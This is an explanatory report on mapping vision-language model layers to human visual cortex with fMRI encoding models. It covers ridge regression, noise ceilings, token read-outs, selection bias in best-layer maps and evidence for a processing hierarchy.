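# Which layers of vision-language models best predict human visual cortex, and how the best layer differs between brain regions

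## Visual areas of the brain, vision-language models and how one predicts the other

Vision-language models are neural networks that learn from images and text together. Neuroscientists compare them with the human visual system by measuring how well activity inside a model predicts activity in the brain. A person in a brain scanner views thousands of photographs, such as one of a man leading a horse down a street, and the model receives the same photographs. The scanner measures how strongly each small block of cortex responds. The model processes each photograph in successive steps, called layers, and each layer represents the photograph as a long list of numbers. Researchers then find the layer that best predicts each block's responses. This layer may differ between a block in V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, and one in the parahippocampal place area, which responds to streets,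 rooms and landscapes. Repeating the comparison for every block produces a map of the visual cortex coloured by model depth.

### The route from V1 to the place area

V1 lies at the back of the head and is laid out like a map, with neighbouring points in the visual field exciting neighbouring points of cortex. Its neurons respond to edges of a particular orientation, and the processing of colour, brightness and direction of motion also starts there, according to *Assessing higher-order visual functions*. The response of a block of V1 therefore depends on what is at one spot in the photograph. It may respond to the line of the horse's back, but it would respond in much the same way to a similar line on a sofa. V2 borders V1, and V3 lies on the far side of V2. Both keep the map-like layout, and the three areas together make up early visual cortex.

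The ventral pathway, which serves object recognition, runs forward from here. Along it, neurons draw on progressively larger parts of the visual field and respond to more complex patterns. *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* describes the sequence in primates as running from oriented edges in V1 to the curvature of an object's outline in V4 and then to complex shapes in the temporal lobe. In human V4, the fMRI experiment in *Mapping curvature domains in human V4 using CBV-sensitive layer-fMRI at 3T* found small patches tuned to curvature, but V4 neurons also have preferences for colour, texture, orientation and motion, and the area's role remains unclear.

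Lateral occipital cortex, in front of V4 and towards the side of the head, responds to the shape of objects. The usual test compares responses to a picture of an object with responses to a scrambled version of it. Margalit, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *The Lateral Occipital Complex shows no net response to object familiarity*, trace the test to a 1995 experiment by Malach and colleagues, in which the region responded more to the intact objects. Coggan, Allen and colleagues (2017), in *Differences in selectivity to natural images in early visual areas (V1–V3)*, found the reverse in V1, V2 and V3, which all responded more to scrambled pictures, with the smallest difference in V3. Scrambling preserves the low-level properties of a picture but destroys the shapes in it, so early visual cortex and lateral occipital cortex evidently respond to different properties of the same picture. In this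 report, V4 and lateral occipital cortex count as intermediate visual areas.

High-level visual cortex contains regions that respond more strongly to one category of image than to others. The fusiform face area (FFA), on the fusiform gyrus on the underside of the brain, responds most to faces. The extrastriate body area (EBA), on the side of the brain where the occipital and temporal lobes meet, responds most to bodies. The parahippocampal place area (PPA) lies nearer the midline and responds most to scenes. Researchers find these regions separately in each person with a short extra scan, called a localizer. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* (van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs, 2026) relied on a localizer in which people saw grey pictures of faces, bodies, places, written characters and objects. A voxel was included in the face region if it responded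 more to faces than to the other categories by a set statistical margin.

A region defined in this way prefers one category but may also respond to other things. Van Dyck and colleagues split the responses of FFA, EBA and PPA to thousands of natural photographs into components and found between 8 and 20 per region that recurred in all four people they studied. Most components related to the region's preferred category, but some did not, even in the most selective voxels. Stoinski, Konkle and Hebart (2026), in *Principles of coarse-scale functional organization in occipitotemporal cortex*, tested 15 object properties against three people's brain responses to 8,640 images. The face and body regions preferred animate things, and the place area preferred inanimate and large ones, but many of the properties are correlated and none clearly dominated. A model layer can therefore predict FFA well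 by separating animate from inanimate things, without representing anything specific to faces.

### The parts of a vision-language model

A multimodal large language model (LLM) is a vision-language model that answers in text. It first cuts the photograph of the horse into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, so that an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches. It flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector. The patch vectors then pass through the vision encoder, a stack of transformer layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates every patch vector with information from the others. Vo (2026) explains in *From Pixels to Prompts* that the final vectors carry both local detail and the structure of the whole picture. For example, the vector for a patch of brown hide can reflect that the hide belongs to a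 horse.

The connector, usually a small network, then converts the encoder's output into vectors of the size that the language model uses for words. These vectors, called image tokens, join the text tokens (words or pieces of words) of the user's question in one sequence, which the language-model layers process as a whole. The last layer outputs a probability for every possible next token, given the image and all the text so far. The model picks a token, appends it and runs again until the answer is complete. Some designs instead keep the image vectors outside the sequence, and the language-model layers access them through a separate step called cross-attention.

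A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector that the layer outputs for it. Researchers compare hidden states with brain activity, and they have to choose which tokens to take them from. Oota, Jindal and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating Instruction-Tuning (in Multi-Modal Models) with Vision-Language Processing (in the Brain)*, gave three multimodal LLMs a photograph with one of ten instructions, such as a request for a caption or for the number of animals. They then averaged the hidden states of the tokens each model wrote in its answer. For each of the 32 layers, this gave 4,096 numbers per photograph, which they compressed to 1,024. These numbers depend on the instruction as well as the photograph. Another study might average over the image tokens instead, and so test something different in the same layer.

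CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a separate text encoder instead of such a chain. Each encoder reduces its input to one vector. Contrastive training moves the vectors of a photograph and its caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. CLIP generates no text, and its image encoder never receives any, so language influences that encoder only through training. Many multimodal LLMs use a CLIP image encoder as their vision encoder, so results on its layers are relevant to both kinds of model. However, a study's "CLIP" results may come from either encoder. Oota and colleagues, for example, took their CLIP scores from the text encoder, which they gave captions written by people.

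### From a layer to a prediction

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by a few seconds. It divides the brain into voxels, the smallest volumes it measures separately. A voxel 1.8 mm wide holds hundreds of thousands of neurons, so its response is a coarse sum of their activity. In studies that use still photographs, researchers usually estimate a single number for how strongly each voxel responded each time an image was shown.

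An encoding model predicts that number from a layer of the network. Write $z_\ell(x)$ for the numbers that layer $\ell$ gives for photograph $x$, and $y_v(x)$ for the measured response of voxel $v$. The prediction is a weighted sum plus a constant:

$$\hat{y}_v(x) = w_v^{\top} z_\ell(x) + b_v$$

Ridge regression, the usual way to find the weights, minimises

$$\sum_{x \in \text{training}} \big(y_v(x) - \hat{y}_v(x)\big)^2 + \alpha \lVert w_v \rVert^2$$

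The sum is the ordinary squared error. The next term penalises large weights, which is necessary because a layer can have far more numbers than there are photographs. With 196 patch vectors of 768 numbers each, a layer has about 150,000 predictors, while one person in the largest photograph dataset has seen at most 10,000 images. Without the penalty, the regression could fit the training responses perfectly, including their noise, and then fail to predict responses to new photographs. Researchers set the strength of the penalty, $\alpha$, by testing several values on parts of the training data left out of the fit.

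Brain predictivity is the correlation between predicted and measured responses to photographs that were not used in the fitting, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) used this procedure in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* to score more than 600 vision models on eight brain datasets. They deliberately kept the read-out linear. A more powerful read-out would extract more information from each layer, but it would do some of the computation itself, so the score would be a poorer measure of what the layer makes directly available.

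Even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1, because the same person's voxel responds differently each time the same photograph appears. The noise ceiling estimates the best possible score. Allen, St-Yves and colleagues, in *A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, treat each response as a signal that depends only on the image, plus random noise. They scale a voxel's responses to a variance of 1, estimate the noise variance $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ from the spread across repeated showings of the same image, and take the remainder as the signal variance $\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}$. If a researcher averages $n$ showings, the share of variance that a model could in principle explain is

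$$NC = 100 \times \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/n}$$

For a typical voxel in visual cortex, they obtained a ceiling of 36% with three showings, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.60. The same formula gives a ceiling of about 16% for a single showing, or a correlation of 0.40. A raw score of 0.45 is therefore good for three averaged showings, because it is three quarters of the attainable correlation.

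Many studies divide their scores by a ceiling, but the ceilings differ. Oota and colleagues used an estimate of how well the responses of some participants predict those of another. This ceiling leaves out any signal that is reliable in one person but not shared with the others, so the resulting scores are not on the same scale as scores divided by a ceiling that includes that signal. The ceiling does not affect which layer best predicts a single voxel, because it is the same for every layer. It can matter when a study averages over a region, because the division gives noisy voxels more weight.

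Representational similarity analysis compares a model layer with a brain region without fitting any weights. For every pair of images in a set, the researcher computes how different the two activity patterns are across the region's voxels, for instance as one minus their correlation. The same calculation on the model layer gives a second table of differences, and the score is the correlation between the two tables. Allen and colleagues compared brain tables with one built from the images' category labels, which matched ventral temporal cortex, where the face and place regions lie, much better than early visual areas. The method usually scores a whole region at once, and its basic form gives each of a layer's numbers a fixed weight, whereas ridge regression can give more weight to the few that predict a voxel's activity. The two methods may therefore favour different layers for the same region,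 even with identical data.

### Photographs and films

Most of the evidence from still images comes from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which Allen and colleagues collected over a year. They screened 14 people and kept the 8 with the best data. Each person was meant to see 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes three times each, over 40 sessions in a 7-tesla MRI scanner. Of these photographs, 1,000 were to be the same for all eight people. Four people finished. The other four completed 30 to 32 sessions, so they saw fewer images and did not see all of those three times. Later studies often keep only the four complete participants, as Oota and colleagues and van Dyck and colleagues did. The 1,000 shared photographs make a convenient test set.

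Participants kept their eyes on the centre of the screen and reported whether they had seen each photograph before. Because their gaze was steady, a given part of the picture always fell on the same V1 voxels. This helps when predicting V1 from a layer's features if the patches are kept in order, but averaging over all patches discards their positions. Because of the recognition task, the brain responses also reflect some memory as well as vision.

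The Courtois NeuroMod project collected about 200 hours of fMRI from each of six people, including some 70 hours watching the sitcom *Friends* and 10 hours watching films (Boyle, Pinsard and Bellec, 2025, *CNeuroMod Data Collection Complete*). The films were *The Bourne Supremacy*, *The Wolf of Wall Street*, *Hidden Figures* and the nature documentary *Life*. Participants watched *Hidden Figures* and *Life* twice. *Multi-modal brain encoding models for multi-modal stimuli* (2025) held out *Life* as the test film and averaged the responses from its two viewings to reduce noise.

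These recordings are coarser than those for the photographs. The 3-tesla scanner took one image of the brain every 1.49 seconds, with voxels 2 mm wide (*The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, 2026). One widely used release is coarser still, because it averages the voxels into 1,000 parcels covering the whole cortex. Gifford, Bersch and colleagues used that release for a public competition, *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025), with data from four of the six people. Their simple baseline model, which combined visual, sound and language features, reached an average correlation of 0.20 on an unseen season of *Friends* and 0.09 on films of other kinds. Those averages include parcels that have little to do with vision, so they look low beside scores from visual cortex alone. Films also contain speech, so a layer may predict a region's responses because of the dialogue rather than the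 picture.

### The hierarchy hypothesis

Both the ventral pathway and an image-processing network build complex features out of simple ones. Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, ran a million images through an 11-layer network to find the ones that activated each unit most. Units in early layers responded most strongly to edges, orientations and colours, and units in later layers to textures, shapes and objects. The network had learned without labels or any task, so the progression does not depend on language.

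The hierarchy hypothesis states that early layers best predict early visual cortex, deep layers best predict high-level visual cortex, and intermediate layers best predict the areas in between. It gained acceptance through work on convolutional networks, an older kind of vision model. It needs to be tested for vision-language models, and it would be false for them if deep layers best predicted V1 voxels or if the same depth best predicted every region.

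In a multimodal LLM, the word "early" is ambiguous. A model might have 24 layers in its vision encoder and 32 more in its language model. If layers are counted across both, the hypothesis predicts that the first encoder layers best match V1 and the language-model layers best match high-level cortex. But some studies test only the language-model layers, and even the first of those receives an image that the full encoder has already processed. A looser version of the hypothesis predicts the same order within the language model, with V1 matched to its first layers and the place area to later ones, although the analogy with the ventral pathway does not require this.

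## How the best layer is chosen for each voxel

To make a layer preference map, researchers repeat one short calculation for every voxel and every layer. In their still-image study of three multimodal LLMs, Oota and colleagues analysed 13,000 to 16,000 voxels per person and 33 layers per model, so one person's map for one model and one instruction required about half a million regressions. Each voxel gets a single colour marking its preferred layer, which depends on what the researchers extracted from the model, how they fitted the regressions and how noisy the brain data were.

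### The calculation

The model first processes each photograph, usually together with an instruction, and the researchers save the hidden states of every layer. A language model with $L$ transformer layers gives $L+1$ sets of hidden states if they include the embedding layer, which holds the vectors that enter the first transformer layer. The map in the still-image study uses 33 colours for models with 32 transformer layers, presumably because it includes the embedding layer. The same layer's number can differ by one between studies that count differently.

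The researchers then reduce each layer to one vector per photograph. If $h_{\ell,t}(x)$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$ for photograph $x$, and $T$ is the set of tokens they read out, the vector is

$$h_\ell(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} h_{\ell,t}(x)$$

The set $T$ may contain every word of the model's answer or just one token.

Many studies shorten this vector with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors differ most from one photograph to the next and keeps only the first 1,024 or so:

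$$z_\ell(x) = P_\ell^{\top}\big(h_\ell(x) - \bar{h}_\ell\big)$$

Here $\bar{h}_\ell$ is the average vector over the training photographs, and the columns of $P_\ell$ are the directions. Both should come from the training photographs alone, so that the model contains no information about the test photographs before the test.

Subtracting the average matters because a model's vectors can be nearly the same for every input. Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models*, compared models with the brain activity of 32 people playing Atari-style video games. When they asked one vision-language model for its next action, 97.3% of the total squared length of its vectors came from a component common to all game levels. The remaining 2.7% varied with what was happening in the game, and only that part can predict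 changes in brain activity.

PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, which need not be the ones that predict a given voxel. In the game study, the vision-language model reached an average correlation of 0.021 across the cortex with features cut to 8 dimensions. More dimensions raised this to 0.029, but going from 64 to 1,024 brought no significant gain. That is somewhat reassuring, though these are averages, so PCA may still have worsened predictions for individual voxels.

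Next comes the ridge regression. Let $Z_\ell$ be a matrix with one row per training photograph and $Y$ a matrix of brain responses with one column per voxel. The weights for all voxels at layer $\ell$ are then

$$W_\ell = \big(Z_\ell^{\top} Z_\ell + \alpha I\big)^{-1} Z_\ell^{\top} Y$$

Each column of $W_\ell$ holds the weights for one voxel. The inverse is the slowest part of the computation, but it does not depend on the brain data, so all voxels with the same penalty $\alpha$ can share it. This makes half a million regressions feasible on an ordinary computer.

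If one layer's features are numerically larger than another's, smaller weights give the same prediction, so the same $\alpha$ penalises that layer less. To compare layers fairly, researchers usually rescale every feature to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In the game study, Oota and colleagues chose $\alpha$ from values between 10 and 1,000.

A layer can predict a voxel best partly because the regression penalty suits its number of predictors. This could have happened in *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain* (Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel, 2026), which predicted the brain activity of 23 people playing arcade games from networks trained to play the same games. These networks are not vision-language models, but the mapping procedure is the same. The first layer had about 10,000 predictors and the fourth about 500, yet the regression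 used the same penalty strength for every voxel, which the researchers had chosen because it performed well on average. The problem is smaller for vision-language models because transformer layers all have the same width and PCA gives them the same number of predictors.

For films and games, the regression must also account for the lag of several seconds between the picture and the blood response. It uses the features from several earlier moments and learns separate weights for each. The game study used delays of 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds.

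The fitted weights then predict each voxel's response to photographs outside the training set. With $n$ test photographs, the score of layer $\ell$ for voxel $v$ is the correlation

$$r_{v,\ell} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_{v,i} - \bar{y}_v)(\hat{y}_{v,\ell,i} - \bar{\hat{y}}_{v,\ell})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_{v,i} - \bar{y}_v)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{y}_{v,\ell,i} - \bar{\hat{y}}_{v,\ell})^2}}$$

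where $y_{v,i}$ is the measured response to test photograph $i$ and $\hat{y}_{v,\ell,i}$ is the prediction from layer $\ell$. The still-image study tested on the 1,000 shared photographs and trained on each person's other 9,000.

If $c_v$ is the voxel's noise ceiling, expressed as a correlation, the best layer is the one with the highest normalised score:

$$\ell^*(v) = \arg\max_{\ell}\; \frac{r_{v,\ell}}{c_v}$$

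Plotting software then gives the voxel the colour of $\ell^*(v)$ and draws it on a flattened picture of the cortex.

### Why the ceiling leaves the colours unchanged

Since $c_v$ is the same positive number for every layer, $r_{v,a} > r_{v,b}$ implies $r_{v,a}/c_v > r_{v,b}/c_v$, so dividing by $c_v$ does not change which layer is best. Squaring the correlations to obtain explained variance does not change it either, provided they are positive. The ceiling can still determine which voxels appear on the map. In the still-image study, for example, Oota and colleagues excluded voxels with a ceiling below 0.05.

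Averages over a region behave differently. The table gives an example with three invented voxels and five layers. Each cell shows the raw correlation, followed in brackets by the correlation divided by the voxel's ceiling.

| Voxel | Ceiling | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 (0.50) | 0.42 (0.70) | 0.33 (0.55) | 0.30 (0.50) | 0.24 (0.40) | 2 |
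| B | 0.50 | 0.30 (0.60) | 0.34 (0.68) | 0.35 (0.70) | 0.30 (0.60) | 0.25 (0.50) | 3 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.04 (0.20) | 0.06 (0.30) | 0.09 (0.45) | 0.14 (0.70) | 0.12 (0.60) | 4 |
| Mean | | 0.21 (0.43) | 0.27 (0.56) | 0.26 (0.57) | 0.25 (0.60) | 0.20 (0.50) | 2 (4) |

Dividing by the ceiling does not change any voxel's best layer, but it changes the best layer for the mean score from 2 to 4. Voxel C, the noisiest of the three, has a ceiling of only 0.20, so the division multiplies its scores by five. Its scores are highest at layer 4, and after the division they are large enough to determine the best layer for the mean. Two studies could therefore report different best layers for the same region, from the same data, only because one of them divided by the ceiling.

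The map would show all three voxels in this example in equally strong colours, even though they differ in how far the best layer leads and how well it predicts the voxel. Layer 2 is clearly the best for voxel A. For voxel B, layer 3 beats layer 2 by only 0.01, a difference that another set of test photographs could easily reverse. Voxel C's best raw correlation is only 0.14.

### What "layer 20" refers to

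The choice of tokens changes what a layer number means. This is clearest at the input to the first transformer layer.

| Read-out | Before the first transformer layer | At layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the generated words | Average embedding of the words in the answer | State of the model while it writes, averaged over the answer |
| Hidden state at the last decoding step | Embedding of one word near the end of the answer | State from which the model predicts its final token |
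| Token that closes the image | The same vector for every photograph | Image content that has reached this token through attention |
| Patches of the vision encoder | Pixel values of each patch, multiplied by a learned matrix | Visual features at each position, before any language model |

The still-image study averaged hidden states over the generated words. If the model describes a photograph as "a dog running on a beach", the read-out at the embedding layer is the average of those words' vectors, so the photograph affects it only through the model's choice of words. From the first transformer layer on, each word's hidden state can also draw on the image tokens, the instruction and the earlier words. In this read-out, the lowest layers of the language model are therefore closer to a word list than to the edge detectors at the bottom of a vision encoder, and there is no obvious reason why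 they should match V1.

The length of the answer also affects the vector read out from the model. The question "How many animals are there in the image?" may produce a single number, so the vector is one word's hidden state. A request for a caption produces a sentence, so the vector is an average over many words' hidden states, in which "a" and "on" count as much as "dog". If the model mistakenly calls the dog a wolf, the vector also changes, although the photograph and the brain response do not.

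*Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (Oota, Pahwa and colleagues, 2025) applied the same averaging to film clips, with 13 instructions instead of ten. It also tested a string of hash marks in place of the instruction. With real instructions, the best layer changed gradually from sensory to higher-level regions. With the hash marks, this gradient disappeared and early layers predicted activity best across the cortex. The video was the same in both cases, so the map of best layers depends on the text the model receives and produces as well as on the video.

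For each two-second brain image, the game study gave the model four frames from the participant's own game and a prompt, and the model wrote a reply. The study used a single hidden state, the one from which the model predicted the last token of the reply, not counting the end-of-answer marker. Replies differed in length, so the position of this hidden state varied between brain images. It can in principle combine information from all four frames, the prompt and the reply so far, but the model uses it mainly to predict one more token, which might be a direction of movement or only a full stop.

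At the embedding layer, this read-out contains just one word, so image information can reach it only through the choice of that word. The embedding layer still tied for the best score in one group of higher visual areas, with a correlation of 0.016. The likely explanation is that the word varied somewhat with the game or the situation, and so did the brain activity, though at such a low correlation chance may also have played a part. The score is hardly evidence that these areas process images as the embedding layer does.

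The prompt can change the representation as much as the layer does. Oota and colleagues compared one vision-language model's vectors for 126 game levels under nine different prompts, after subtracting each prompt's average vector. They used centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that equals 1 when two sets of vectors arrange the levels in the same way. Pairs of different prompts scored between 0.03 and 0.17, which means the arrangement of the levels differed greatly from prompt to prompt.

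They also tested two read-outs on the same text. For Qwen3.5, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, the average correlation was 0.012 when they used the last token of the reasoning and 0.036 when they averaged over all of it. This threefold difference came from pooling alone and is larger than most differences between neighbouring layers. It does not show that pooling changes which layer is best, but it is a good reason not to compare layer numbers across studies with different read-outs.

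A third option avoids generated text. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, used the special token that marks the end of the image in Qwen3-VL, a family of multimodal LLMs. They chose it because it comes after all the image tokens and can attend to every one, so it can summarise the whole picture, and because it stands at the boundary between the image and the text. Tokens in these models attend only to what comes before them, so an instruction placed after the image cannot affect this token. That makes it a purer measure of the picture than anything taken from the answer.

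The closing token has a drawback for layer maps. It enters the language model as the same vector for every photograph, so at the embedding layer it cannot predict anything. Attention then copies information about the picture into it from the image tokens, layer by layer. A low score at layer 3 may mean that little has been copied so far, even if the image tokens at that layer already contain everything needed to predict a V1 voxel. A map made from the closing token would therefore tend to favour later layers. E and colleagues compared the last layer, the second-to-last and the last four combined, but did not make a layer map. They used representational similarity analysis on small spheres of voxels to see where extra training had brought the model closer to the brain. In the one participant for whom they showed all three options, the improvements appeared in similar places. This indicates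 that the result is stable near the top of the model, but the lower layers were not tested.

Vision-encoder patches give the most direct read-out, since they involve no instruction or answer and can be kept in order. Layer numbers in the encoder don't correspond to those in the language model. Layer 20 is near the end of a 24-layer encoder, whereas layer 20 of a language model comes after the whole encoder. If encoder layer 3 best predicts one V1 voxel and language-model layer 3 best predicts another, the two results therefore support different conclusions.

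### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose that all 33 layers predict a voxel equally well, with a true correlation of 0.40. The measured scores will still differ, because 1,000 test photographs give only an estimate. The standard error of a correlation is roughly

$$SE(r) \approx \frac{1-r^2}{\sqrt{n-1}} = \frac{1-0.16}{\sqrt{999}} \approx 0.027$$

or about 0.03. Some layers will score above 0.40 by luck and others below, and picking the highest means picking the luckiest. If the errors were independent from layer to layer and followed a normal distribution, the largest of 33 would lie on average 2.08 standard errors above the true value:

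$$0.40 + 2.08 \times 0.027 \approx 0.455$$

The best layer's score would therefore be about 0.055 too high, and chance would determine which layer came out best, since no layer was actually better than the others.

The inflation grows with the number of candidates. The factor is 1.63 with 12 layers and 2.08 with 33, so comparing models by their best layers slightly favours models with more layers. If a researcher also picked the best of ten instructions for each voxel, there would be 330 candidates, and the expected inflation would rise to about 0.077.

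In practice the errors are far from independent, because all layers share the same test photographs and the same noise in the voxel. Neighbouring layers also make similar predictions, because each transformer layer adds its output to what it received from the one before. In *High-level visual prediction errors in early visual cortex*, Richter, Kietzmann and de Lange (2024) reported that neighbouring layers of AlexNet, an older vision-only network, correlated and explained much of the same variance. They therefore did not put all the layers into one regression.

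If the errors of any two layers correlate at $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. For example, if we assume $\rho = 0.9$, it falls from 0.055 to about 0.017. Error shared by all layers raises or lowers their scores together, so it doesn't change which layer scores highest.

The same reasoning shows how far to trust a colour. The standard error of the difference between two layers is

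$$SE(r_a - r_b) \approx SE(r)\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

which for $\rho = 0.9$ is about 0.012. Voxel B in the table preferred layer 3 to layer 2 by 0.01. If that were the true difference, a new set of 1,000 test photographs would reverse the order about one time in five. A region full of such voxels would look speckled on the map, even though every voxel in it had the same true preference. The opposite error is possible too. Some studies smooth the brain data before the analysis, so that neighbouring voxels share part of their signal and their noise. The game study used a smoothing kernel 8 mm wide. A patch of uniform colour a few millimetres across is then weaker evidence than the number of voxels in it suggests.

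In film and game recordings, brain images taken two seconds apart resemble each other, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 responses to separate photographs, and the formula for the standard error gives too small a value. To test whether a score exceeded chance, Oota and colleagues cut the predictions into blocks of ten consecutive images and shuffled the blocks 5,000 times, which removes the match with the brain data but keeps the resemblance between neighbouring moments. They also held out complete scanner runs for testing, so that no test moment directly followed a training moment.

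### Separate data, full profiles and tests between regions

The simplest way to avoid the inflated score is to choose the layer on one set of photographs and score it on another. With 9,000 training photographs, a researcher could fit the regressions on 8,000, use the other 1,000 to choose the penalty and the layer, and then score the chosen layer on the test set. Luck in the choice does not carry over to the test photographs, so the reported score has no selection bias. The choice can still be wrong, particularly for a voxel like B.

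Few layer maps follow this procedure. In the game study, Oota and colleagues chose the best layer using the same held-out scores they reported, and acknowledged that the peaks were "slightly optimistic". In the still-image study, the scores for whole regions were averages over all layers, so selection did not inflate them, but the layer map used the highest score for each voxel.

The game study addressed this problem by reporting the scores of all the layers it sampled and checking that its conclusions did not depend on the layer chosen. These scores show whether the best layer stands out. In one analysis, which corrected for the similarity between successive brain images, a vision-language model's average correlation over the whole cortex was 0.033 at layer 4 and between 0.030 and 0.032 at layers 11, 18, 21 and 28, with standard errors of 0.001 to 0.002. Layer 4 scored highest of the five,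 but the profile is almost flat, partly because it averages over regions with different best layers. The study also listed the best layers for groups of regions, with earlier peaks in visual than in frontal areas, but it presented this pattern as descriptive and did not claim a statistically established hierarchy.

Another check is to repeat the analysis with neighbouring layers. Richter and colleagues used layer 2 of AlexNet to represent simple visual features and layer 8 to represent complex ones. They got comparable results with layer 1 or 3 in place of layer 2, and with layer 7 in place of layer 8. A conclusion that holds across neighbouring layers is about early and late layers in general, and a layer map can usually support nothing more specific.

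Researchers can also measure directly how uncertain each voxel's colour is. They draw 1,000 photographs at random from the test set, allowing repeats, then recompute every layer's score and record which layer scores highest. After a few hundred repetitions, layer 2 might have scored highest almost every time for voxel A, but only some of the time for voxel B, with layer 3 highest in the rest. This takes little compute because it reuses the existing predictions instead of rerunning the regressions. The map could then show uncertain voxels in paler colours.

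The hierarchy hypothesis concerns regions, so the most relevant test asks whether the mix of best layers differs between them. Haberland and colleagues carried out such a test on the most advanced of their game-playing networks. They assigned each voxel with a significant prediction to its best layer. In every region they then compared the voxels that preferred one of the three early layers with those that preferred one of the two late ones. The shares have to add up to 1, so a rise in one forces a fall in the other, and shares near 0 or 1 suit an ordinary t-test badly. A log-ratio avoids both difficulties:

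$$g = \log\frac{p_{\text{early}}}{p_{\text{late}}}$$

The ratio is 0 when the best layer comes from each group equally often and positive when it comes from the early layers more often. It was significantly higher in V1 and V2 than in the parietal and frontal regions further along the visuomotor pathway (pairwise t-tests, corrected for multiple comparisons).

This approach is more robust than reading colours off a map, because random errors in single voxels largely cancel out in the proportions. But it can mistake a difference in noise between regions for a difference in layer preference. In a very noisy voxel the best layer is close to random, and with three early layers and two late ones, random choices give a ratio of 3 to 2. Two regions could therefore have the same true preference for early layers, yet early layers might come out best in 90% of voxels in the region with clean data and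 only 65% in the noisy one. The log-ratios would be 2.2 and 0.6, and with enough participants the difference would be significant. A convincing test would compare voxels with similar noise ceilings.

A voxel that early layers predict best is not necessarily in an early visual area. In that study, early layers best predicted many voxels in the primary motor cortex, which controls movement. This may be because button presses in a game closely follow simple visual details, such as the position of a ball on the screen.

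Some significance tests of best-layer maps don't test whether the best layer is better than the others. Richter and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to compare AlexNet with the brain activity of 33 people. They found the best layer at each point in visual cortex, then tested across people whether the correlations were above zero. The best layers ranged from early ones in early visual cortex to late ones in the fusiform gyrus. The test shows that the network's similarities correspond to those in the brain, but not that the best layer correlates better than the second best. Choosing the best layer first can also bias the test, because the highest of several correlations will be positive on average even in pure noise. A fair test compares the real maximum with the maxima obtained by shuffling the photographs and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layer.

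### One person's map and the group's

Agreement between people is a further check, because each person's scan has its own noise. In the still-image study, Oota and colleagues mapped each of the four participants separately, showing one map in the main text and the others in an appendix. If the same gradient appears in all four maps, noise in a single scan probably isn't the cause. But four people is a small sample. If the order of two regions were random, all four people would still match a predicted order one time in 16. Studies of this kind have to rely mainly on the large amount of data from each person. Haberland and colleagues and Richter and colleagues had less data per person but enough people to test for consistency across them.

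In the film study, by contrast, Oota and colleagues drew their layer maps from an average over four people. Averaging reduces noise and produces a smoother picture, but the best layer of an average need not be anyone's best layer. Take an illustrative voxel location in four people and three layers of a model:

| | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons 1 and 2 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
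| Persons 3 and 4 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Group average | 0.325 | 0.36 | 0.325 |

The group map would show layer 16 at this location, although layer 8 predicts best for two people and layer 24 for the other two. A reader might take this as evidence of an intermediate stage of processing, even though layer 16 is not the best layer for any of the four. Averaging their best layer numbers would also give 16 and hide the disagreement. Listing each person's best layer, or giving the range, would reveal it.

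Such disagreements can arise even if all brains work alike. To average over people, researchers first project each brain onto a standard surface, which lines up the folds of the cortex. The borders of functional regions do not follow the folds exactly, so one point on the standard surface may lie inside the place area in one person and just outside it in another. Averaging could therefore blur a sharp border between two regions into a smooth transition from early to late layers on the group map. Researchers can check whether the transition is real by using individual maps, or regions identified separately in each person with a localizer.

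## Layers of the vision encoder

The hierarchy hypothesis is easiest to test in the vision encoder, which starts from the pixels. In most encoders researchers have mapped, earlier layers match early visual cortex and later layers match high-level cortex. But how strongly encoders follow this order varies widely with their training, and V1 rarely matches the very first layers.

### Convolutional networks

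Researchers first found the order in convolutional networks trained to classify objects. In *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, Güçlü and van Gerven (2014) assigned voxels to the layers of such a network and found that voxels in successive areas of the ventral pathway were assigned to increasingly deep layers.

Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, reached a similar result by another method. They trained an eight-layer network to sort photographs into 683 categories, then showed 118 new photographs of objects in natural settings to the network and to 15 people. They recorded each person with fMRI and with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks the brain's magnetic field millisecond by millisecond but locates its sources poorly. They used representational similarity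 analysis to map the brain regions that matched each layer. The low layers matched only the occipital lobe, at the back of the head. The high layers matched regions further forward, in the ventral pathway and the dorsal pathway, which runs up into the parietal lobe. Because neighbouring layers represent images similarly, the researchers repeated the analysis using only the part of each layer's structure that the other layers lacked, and found the same order.

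The MEG data gave weaker support. Later layers tended to match later brain responses, but the rank correlation between layer number and the time of the best match was only 0.35. Among the first four layers, the correlation was slightly negative.

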